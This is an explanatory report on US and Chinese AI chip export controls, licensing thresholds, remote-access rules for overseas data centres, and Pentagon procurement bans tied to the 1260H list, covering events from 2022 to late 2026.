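# Export controls, procurement rules and AI governance between the United States and China

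## Background: two countries, two kinds of rule and three ways to make them

The United States and China have the two largest artificial intelligence industries in the world, and each government uses its own laws to influence who can build, buy and use the most advanced systems. They do this mainly through export controls, which limit what companies may send abroad, and procurement rules, which limit what government bodies may buy. Both kinds of law are much older than modern AI. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. These became the main American tool against Chinese AI on 7 October 2022, when BIS announced limits on China's access to high-end chips, as *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023) records. On 17 October 2023, BIS tightened those limits to close gaps that had appeared,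 according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. China has used export controls of its own, mostly on minerals. The two governments now bargain with each other over these measures and have committed far less to rules shared with other countries.

### The inputs to AI and who holds them

An AI developer needs data, software, skilled people and a great deal of processing capacity (compute). Data and software are easy to copy, and people can move, but compute depends on chips that few firms know how to make. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, takes thousands of these chips running together for weeks or months. A government that wants some control over AI therefore tends to target the hardware.

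The chips in question are mostly graphics processing units, which carry out many simple calculations at once, along with the fast "high-bandwidth memory" that feeds them data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia, an American company; Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, so most of the chips that Washington controls by law are made outside the United States. China's main domestic supplier is Huawei. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's. A crisis over Taiwan would hurt both countries, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors.

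Chip factories depend on machines that only a handful of companies can build. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, names the important ones: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them in China. According to CSIS, the American controls first blocked chips, then the software and machinery for making them, then the components for building the machinery.

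The further down the supply chain a government applies export controls, the less it can do alone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) shows that direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025, while China's imports of such equipment from all countries rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025. More of it came from Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and several other countries. Some of those machines may still be American, since the US figures leave out sales that pass through third countries.

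China has the advantage in critical minerals. It controls much of the supply of gallium, germanium and the rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other products. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which issues the country's export licences, announced new licensing rules on rare earths and other industrial inputs. The Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese exports of some of the covered goods, including rare earth magnets, then slowed sharply and in places almost stopped for buyers in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe. A mineral shortage affects AI developers only indirectly, through the factories that make chips and machines. It also affects makers of cars and weapons, which is a large part of why it is useful to Beijing as a bargaining tool.

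Cloud capacity consists of data centres that rent out computing over a network. Renting gives a developer remote access, the use of chips without possession of them, so a company in Beijing can train a model on American chips in Malaysia without importing any. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to locations in the United States, and about 10% to locations in China. The 71% includes compute the five companies own abroad, for example in Singapore, while the 72% covers only compute inside the United States, whoever owns it.

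Such data centres abroad are difficult to control. In September 2026 the Chinese company Tencent reportedly signed a five-year lease with Oracle for data centres in Southeast Asia, where it could train models on Nvidia chips that it is not allowed to import. Oracle reportedly cancelled the deal in November under pressure from the Trump administration.

### Export controls, licences, procurement rules and party lists

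An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to listed parties, without a government licence. For example, a Chinese factory that makes controlled rare earth magnets for electric car motors needs a licence from MOFCOM before it can ship them to a carmaker in Germany. Some controls ban exports outright. China's draft revision of its catalogue of controlled technologies, published in October 2026, includes both kinds. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, and 23 of the 40 concern AI.

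An export licence is the government's permission for a particular controlled export, and it can carry conditions. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to sell China chips like the H200, an Nvidia product one generation behind the company's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Under the new terms, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

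A procurement rule governs what government bodies, and often their contractors, may buy and from whom. It doesn't restrict sales to anyone else. For example, the law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* describes a ban that, since 30 June 2026, has barred the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts to buy from TP-Link Technologies, a Chinese maker of home internet routers. The ban applies only to the Pentagon, a very large customer, and doesn't affect the routers that families buy.

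The Pentagon's ban applies to TP-Link because the company is on a party list, a published list of companies or people subject to some restriction. Two American lists come up constantly in this field and are easily confused. BIS's Entity List restricts sales to the parties it names. An American chip distributor checks a new customer against it before shipping, because controlled exports to anyone on it need a licence that BIS often refuses. The Pentagon's 1260H List names "Chinese military companies" and mainly restricts buying from them. The update of 8 June 2026 added 65 names, including the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu. The 1260H List had little legal force at first, and WilmerHale describes its early purpose as "name and shame", but Congress later attached the purchasing bans.

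### Unilateral, bilateral and multilateral action

A measure is unilateral when one state decides it alone, bilateral when two states agree on it, and multilateral when many states agree on common rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention is multilateral because nearly every country has accepted the same ban and inspectors.

Export controls and procurement rules are unilateral, even when most of the effect falls on others. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the announcement from BIS (2026).

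Allies that coordinate their export controls still make their own rules. In 2023 the United States persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking machines closer to its own, but each government kept its own law and its own discretion over licences, and the controls still differ. Neither country publicly calls China a country of concern, the Congressional Research Service notes, and both generally lack the American power to control a product again when a foreign buyer sells it on.

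Two unilateral rules can also apply to the same chips. After BIS opened the way for H200 sales, China set up its own approval process for imports. In November 2026, an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending import approval from Beijing.

Rules like these become bilateral only when each government changes its own in exchange for changes by the other. In the clearest case so far, in November 2025, each agreed to suspend a recent measure for a year. The United States suspended its recent extension of the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list, and China suspended its new October licensing rules. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) implemented the American half of the agreement, and BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The exchange created no common rule, and each government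 can still reinstate its own measure.

Some former American officials have publicly objected to the practice because it means negotiating national security decisions in exchange for trade concessions, which Washington had refused to do in the past, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new BIS rule took effect, but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

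### How a trade rule can govern AI

Rules about chips or purchases affect AI governance by settling who has access to the technology, on what conditions, and who must report what to whom. They do not normally tell developers how to test a model. The November 2026 rule restricts access by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that will rent significant capacity to Chinese companies. The H200 licences set conditions. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which published China's draft catalogue, requires reporting. Although the catalogue is still a draft, companies must already register before they export any of the 40 technologies and state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. Occasionally the link to AI safety is direct. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two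 new models, after officials reportedly found possible ways around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a few weeks later, by which time Anthropic had promised to report malicious activity and to work with the government on future releases. Beijing also gives safety reasons for its rules. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a MOFCOM spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that the draft would help keep AI under human control and advance its international governance. The ministry was explaining its own policy, however, and the Congressional Research Service thinks China has used earlier export controls partly to press Washington into loosening US controls.

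### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS announces controls on advanced chips and chipmaking for China | *The United States Announces Export Controls* |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the 2022 controls | CSET |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan for AI chips | Congressional Research Service |
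| October 2025 | MOFCOM announces new licensing rules on rare earths and other inputs | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2025 | Washington and Beijing each agree to suspend a recent export rule for a year | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes case-by-case review for some chip sales to China | BIS |
| 30 June 2026 | The Pentagon's ban on contracts with 1260H companies takes effect | WilmerHale |
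| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to set up an AI safety channel | CBS News |
| 16 October 2026 | MOFCOM publishes draft export limits on 23 AI technologies | MOFCOM |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS's rule on remote access takes effect and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

### Five views of these measures

One camp in Washington wants to deny China advanced chips because it considers compute the input China is least able to replace. An opposing camp wants to sell American chips widely so that developers everywhere, including in China, come to depend on American suppliers. China's government claims a right to equal access while building up its own supply, and wants countries to set the rules for AI through the United Nations. Supporters of a two-power agreement think Washington and Beijing should negotiate directly because together they have most of the capability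 that any limit would have to cover. Advocates of multilateral rules argue that advanced AI poses risks to every country, so many countries should write the rules and be bound by them.

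## How US export licensing decides who can use advanced AI chips

In practice, whether the US denies chips to China or sells them widely depends on how BIS handles individual shipments. Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders 100 servers, each holding eight Nvidia H100 chips, from a server maker in Taiwan. Before shipping, the server maker has to work out whether American law applies to the servers, how the rules classify them, where they are going, who will receive them and what the recipient will do with them. If any of the answers means the sale needs a licence, BIS decides whether to grant one and on what conditions.

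### Why American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, and the servers in this example may never enter the United States, but American law still applies to them under the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends US export controls to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. Leading chip factories all use some American machines, and chip designers rely heavily on American design software, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip in the world.

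The foreign direct product rule dates back to the Cold War, but few people outside the field had heard of it until 2020, when the US government used it to cut Huawei off from TSMC. BIS wrote a version for advanced chips in October 2022. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions for chipmaking equipment and for certain companies on the Entity List. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them.

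The version for advanced chips applies worldwide, and the November 2026 rule preserved that scope, as Morrison Foerster note. The chips therefore stay under American jurisdiction after the first sale, though not every sale needs a licence. If the Malaysian company sells its servers to a buyer in Thailand, the sale is a "reexport" under US law. A sale to another company in Malaysia is an "in-country transfer". Either can need a licence from Washington, even if no American is involved.

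### Measuring the chip

The next step is classification. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), a single number meant to capture how much computing it can do:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A "Mac" is a multiply-accumulate, the step that AI models repeat most, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of these steps per second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to store each number the chip processes. Chips can usually work faster with fewer bits, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it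 works at lower precision. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest score counts.

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the standard server version of the H100, assuming "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The TPP formula excludes sparsity, so it uses half the advertised speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. This gives the H100 a TPP of 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. A chip designed for data centres falls into the most tightly controlled category once its TPP reaches 4,800.

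The November 2026 rule uses the same measure and applies when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China. An H100 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so about 760 of them exceed the limit. It takes far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
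| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X (2024) | 2,615 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

About 760 H100s fill 95 servers and draw roughly a megawatt of power. That is a small data centre by current standards, but it is enough to train a serious model slowly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the H100's computing power but slower connections between chips. The same run would take about five months on 758 H100s. Training a frontier model now takes far more compute.

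### Destination, end user and end use

Until November 2026, the Malaysian company in the example could normally have received its servers without a licence. BIS sorts countries into groups, and its chip controls applied to three of them. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia is in none of these groups, but the November 2026 rule extended the controls to it and four other countries. The servers now need a licence unless the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States.

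The seller also has to check who the buyer is. Almost any sale to a buyer on the Entity List needs a licence. For advanced chips, it also matters where the buyer is headquartered. Selling to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company requires the same licence as selling to its parent, even if the chips will never leave Malaysia. BIS issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms on 31 May 2026.

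The last test is end use. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a prohibited use, which in export law includes being aware of a high probability that they are. An exporter that ignores obvious warning signs can therefore break the law even if nobody tells it what the buyer intends. The 800 chips in the example total about 12.7 million TPP. If the Malaysian company plans to rent all of them to a Chinese developer, it exceeds the 12 million limit on remote access, and the sale also needs a licence on that ground. If it sets aside 700 for Chinese customers and rents the rest to Malaysian banks, the Chinese share is about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit.

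### How BIS decides, and what it can demand

When a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which usually consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. How the application is judged depends on BIS's review policy for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, the application fails unless the exporter gives a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the risk of each sale without presuming approval or denial.

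Case-by-case review gives the administration in office wide discretion. BIS could refuse every application or approve nearly all of them without changing the rule. The published rules on China are therefore only a partial guide to how many chips the US government is willing to let through.

Licence conditions, such as quantity limits, reporting to BIS or resale restrictions, give Washington some influence over how a foreign buyer uses the chips after delivery, which an outright ban can't provide. These conditions are useful only if BIS can find out when a buyer breaks them.

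### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first chip controls, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it had the equivalent of a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Connection speed mattered because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls by pointing to China's use of supercomputers and AI in weapons development, military planning and surveillance.

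Nvidia soon began selling China the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power as the A100 and H100 but slower connections that kept them under the limit on connection speed. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped that limit and added one on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip. Without the new limit, a company could have split one powerful chip into several smaller ones that each stayed under the TPP limit. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. BIS wanted to close loopholes and restrict Beijing's ability to buy and make chips critical for military advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The alert also cited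 press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year.

Several more updates came in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of rules from December 2024 onwards on chips, chipmaking equipment and AI. One of them, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covers chip factories and followed reports that chips TSMC made for another customer had ended up in Huawei's AI processors. Factories must now presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the chips' designer. According to the Federal Register, designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for that approval.

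The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 15 January 2025, required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Earlier controls had concerned China and countries through which chips might reach it. Under the new rule, eighteen close allies could buy more or less freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, each faced a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could buy more outside it. Buyers with modest needs could use an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP a year (Faegre Drinker, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s.

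The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the control covered certain advanced models whose weights the developer keeps private. It excluded open-weight models, since anyone can already download them. BIS presented the rule as a way to let trusted buyers get chips while keeping the most powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

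American chipmakers and several allied governments objected to the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and offended dozens of countries by assigning them to a second tier. No replacement followed for eighteen months. The rule was not repealed in that time, and according to Morrison Foerster, companies couldn't be sure which parts of it still applied.

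### The H20, the affiliates rule and the H200

After the 2023 changes, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP is about 2,370, less than a sixth of the H100's, but it has fast memory and is good at running trained models. It needed no licence until April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that one was now required, citing a risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

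Three months later, the administration reversed course and told Nvidia it would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to trade talks in which China had agreed to supply rare earth magnets, and argued that the US should sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Nvidia's chip had the same technical capabilities in August as in April, so a new assessment of the hardware cannot explain the change.

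The affiliates rule of 30 September 2025 extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS hadn't listed. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later as part of the agreement with Beijing (BIS, 2025). The rule returns on 10 January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again.

The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for advanced AI chips than for ordinary goods, such as less advanced chips and factory parts. A subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for advanced AI chips anyway, because of where its parent is headquartered, but an unlisted subsidiary can often buy ordinary goods without one.

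In December 2025 Donald Trump went further than the H20 decision and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in exchange for a 25% payment to the government. The BIS rule that put this into effect in January 2026 applies to any chip with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The H200 is within both limits, at 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP of about 20,920, just under the limit. Nvidia's B200 far exceeds both limits, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for that chip.

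The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Exporters can therefore now apply for licenses to sell a chip that would have been far over the limit in 2023. The current limit is based on two existing products rather than any stated level of danger.

The licence conditions are meant to put American buyers first. Besides staying within the cap of half its American shipments, the exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users, according to the text in the Federal Register. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China to confirm that they are within the limits.

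The testing requirement also helps explain how the government can collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but most of these chips come from Taiwan, so requiring them to pass through the United States for testing lets the government charge a tariff when they arrive. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that a higher semiconductor tariff with the same performance thresholds came in alongside the new licensing policy.

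An American licence does not guarantee a sale, because Beijing also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips. Apart from the duty to screen customers, the H200 terms place few limits on how Chinese buyers use the chips. A Chinese developer that receives licensed H200s can train a frontier model on them.

### The November 2026 rule

None of these changes directly addressed renting chips. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the customer receives results, while the chips and software stay where they are. Chinese developers could therefore legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

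BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap but leaves the old opinion partly in place. The rule requires a licence for the chips rather than the rental. An exporter needs one if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. It says it is concerned that rented computing power could be used to train models that help China develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order by Trump requires it.

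The limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centres", which are sites with a network connection that lets them share resources and balance work as a single system. Suppose the Malaysian company rents 700 H100s to Chinese developers in Malaysia and another 100 at a linked site in Thailand. Each site is under the limit, but together they provide about 12.7 million TPP and need a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and suggests that companies raise the counting method in their comments to BIS.

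BIS has set the new limit on total capacity for Chinese customers at 12 million TPP, which is low enough to affect mid-sized cloud companies as well as the largest ones. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import more than twice that amount, 26.9 million TPP, each year without a licence, although that figure applied to annual purchases rather than total capacity.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips legally and later starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, it needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". For a data-centre company, losing access to the next generation of Nvidia chips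 could be worse than a fine.

This part of the rule is probably the most open to legal challenge. Many of these rental agreements were lawful under the old opinions when the companies signed them. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's current position on the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

The one exemption for particular uses covers the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. These can need many chips, but BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. TikTok's owner ByteDance, for example, could still rent chips to choose videos for its users. Since the same chips can also train language models, a data centre relying on the exemption would need a way to know what its customer is doing with them.

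A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even when no Chinese customer is involved. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Washington can add more countries to the list without writing a new rule. Stan (2026) explained in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exclusion for American-owned buyers depends on monthly reports. The exclusion doesn't free American companies from the limit on renting to China. Oracle can bring H100s into Malaysia for its own data centre without a licence, but it needs one to rent 800 of them to a Chinese developer. The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which have to apply for every shipment.

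Besides the risks it creates for companies, the rule could expose countries that tolerate evasion to import restrictions, tougher licensing or a lower status in the US export control system. It also makes it harder for companies in the affected countries to have advanced chips made abroad, by leaving factories fewer ways to show that a design is not a controlled AI chip.

The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its licence requirement for model weights. That requirement no longer applies when an American developer moves a frontier model's weights to a data centre abroad. American AI export controls now apply mainly to chips and, more recently, to remote access to them. The government can still intervene in individual cases, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

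BIS says the new rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with that of physical shipments, but the two are still not treated quite the same. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A chip sold inside the United States for use there isn't an export, so a rule based on the movement of chips doesn't cover it. Oddly, a Chinese developer may therefore have easier access to American chips in Texas than in Malaysia.

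### Bills in Congress

In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" and said America's most advanced AI chips were not for sale to China. BIS currently decides whether they can be sold there and can rewrite its rules without a vote in Congress, but several bills would reduce its freedom to do so.

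The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, so that BIS could require licences for remote access to chips even when the chips themselves don't move. This would let BIS regulate access by Chinese customers of data centres in the United States. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending, along with the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment.

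The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block exports to China of advanced chips such as the H200, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, a week after the H200 rule took effect. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final version left it out. BIS then added a similar condition to H200 licences, which a later administration can remove.

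## How the United States uses purchasing bans and supplier designations

Congress has left most decisions about chip exports to BIS, but it has written many of the rules on government purchases itself. It puts most of them in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it passes every year. The US government spends more than $700 billion a year on contracts, and companies that depend on that money often change the rest of their business to keep it.

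### How a ban spreads beyond government

Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which targets Huawei and four other Chinese makers of telecoms and surveillance equipment, is the model for later bans on Chinese technology. From August 2019, federal agencies could no longer buy the equipment. From August 2020, they also couldn't sign contracts with any company that used it, even if the company used it only for work unrelated to the government. An American engineering firm could therefore lose a contract to design army barracks because its Nairobi office used Huawei routers.

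Contractors have to check what they use and declare the result to the government. To find out, they ask their suppliers, who ask their own suppliers, so the ban affects companies that have never dealt with a federal agency. A false declaration can lead to a fraud case, and replacing a router is often cheaper than proving that the law allows the company to keep it. Many companies therefore drop a banned supplier even in parts of their business where they could legally keep it.

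Congress has since passed several more bans, most of which interfere less with what contractors do on their own account.

| Rule | Main targets | Start | Covers what contractors use in their other work? | Covers parts inside other products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Huawei, ZTE and three others | August 2019 and August 2020 | Yes | Yes, if the part is substantial or essential |
| Section 805 | Companies on the 1260H List | 30 June 2026 and 30 June 2027 | No | No |
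| Section 1532 | DeepSeek and the fund behind it | January 2026 | No | Unclear |
| Section 5949 | Three Chinese chipmakers | December 2027 | No | Yes |

### The 1260H List

The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" has grown from 20 names under an earlier law to 188, according to Fortune (2026). The update of 8 June 2026 added 17 companies and 48 subsidiaries of companies already on the list. The 17 include Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD, the robot maker Unitree and Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres. The Pentagon had published a similar list in February and withdrawn it immediately without explanation. WilmerHale notes that the February version appeared to drop China's two main memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, while the June version keeps them. On 22 June, China responded to the update with measures against American companies.

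To list a company, the Pentagon must find that the company operates in the United States, directly or indirectly, and that it has one of two kinds of link to China's military. It must either be owned or controlled by, or affiliated with, the armed forces or certain other state bodies, or be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Such contributors include companies that knowingly receive state help through technology programmes run by China's military planning apparatus.

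The drone maker DJI's case shows how broad the second category is. China's economic planning agency had named DJI one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. The Pentagon counted these benefits as help from the military planning apparatus because the agency has ties to China's top military body. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that reasoning in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). DJI objected that Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status and were not on the list, but the court found no evidence for this in the record. Congress has since widened the category to include, for example, companies that Beijing names as "Single Champions" of an industry.

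DJI won on one point. The Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, but it had blacked out its entire explanation. The appeals court held that the lower court was wrong to find enough support in the public evidence, and sent the case back.

Two other Chinese companies won rulings in the same month. On 7 August, a judge in Washington temporarily blocked the listing of the drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec after finding factual flaws in all three of the Pentagon's reasons (Ropes & Gray, 2026). On 18 August, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that the Pentagon must show a company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects the error. These rulings make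 careless listings harder, but they don't stop the Pentagon from listing a company again with better evidence.

A listing also has consequences outside the Pentagon. The Department of Homeland Security cannot sign procurement contracts with listed companies, and the Department of Energy cannot give them grants or loans. DJI told the court that two large customers had stopped buying from it and that several American states had banned their agencies from using its drones. It still remained the market leader, with a reported 90% of the world's consumer drone market, which suggests that a company can survive a listing commercially if its products are hard to replace.

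The list can also affect exports. BIS once told exporters to treat an earlier Pentagon list as a warning sign that a buyer might be a military user, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026). An American company selling to Alibaba may therefore need to do more checks.

### Section 805 and the question of components

Section 805 of the 2024 defence act made the list the basis for a purchasing ban in two stages. In the first stage, which began on 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027, it also may not buy listed companies' goods and services from other suppliers. By late July 2026, the Pentagon had not published detailed rules for contractors. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects the first stage to cover subcontracts with listed companies too.

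Lawyers disagree about how far the ban extends into supply chains. Morrison Foerster advises contractors not to buy from listed companies at all, and says both parts of the ban start in June 2026. The statute is narrower, because its ban on products starts a year later and exempts components. From July 2027, for example, the Pentagon will not be able to buy computer monitors made by BOE, a listed Chinese company, through an American reseller, but it will still be able to buy an American laptop with a BOE screen.

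The exemption is harder to apply to software. Alibaba publishes open-weight models called Qwen, which other companies can build into their own products. If an American company sells the Pentagon an assistant based on Qwen, the Pentagon will have to decide whether the model is a component of the assistant or an Alibaba product that it may not buy.

### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June 2026, saying that its listing had "no basis in fact or law" and that its board had no military ties, according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). It also challenged a separate law, which took effect on 30 June, that bars the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbying firm also represents a listed company.

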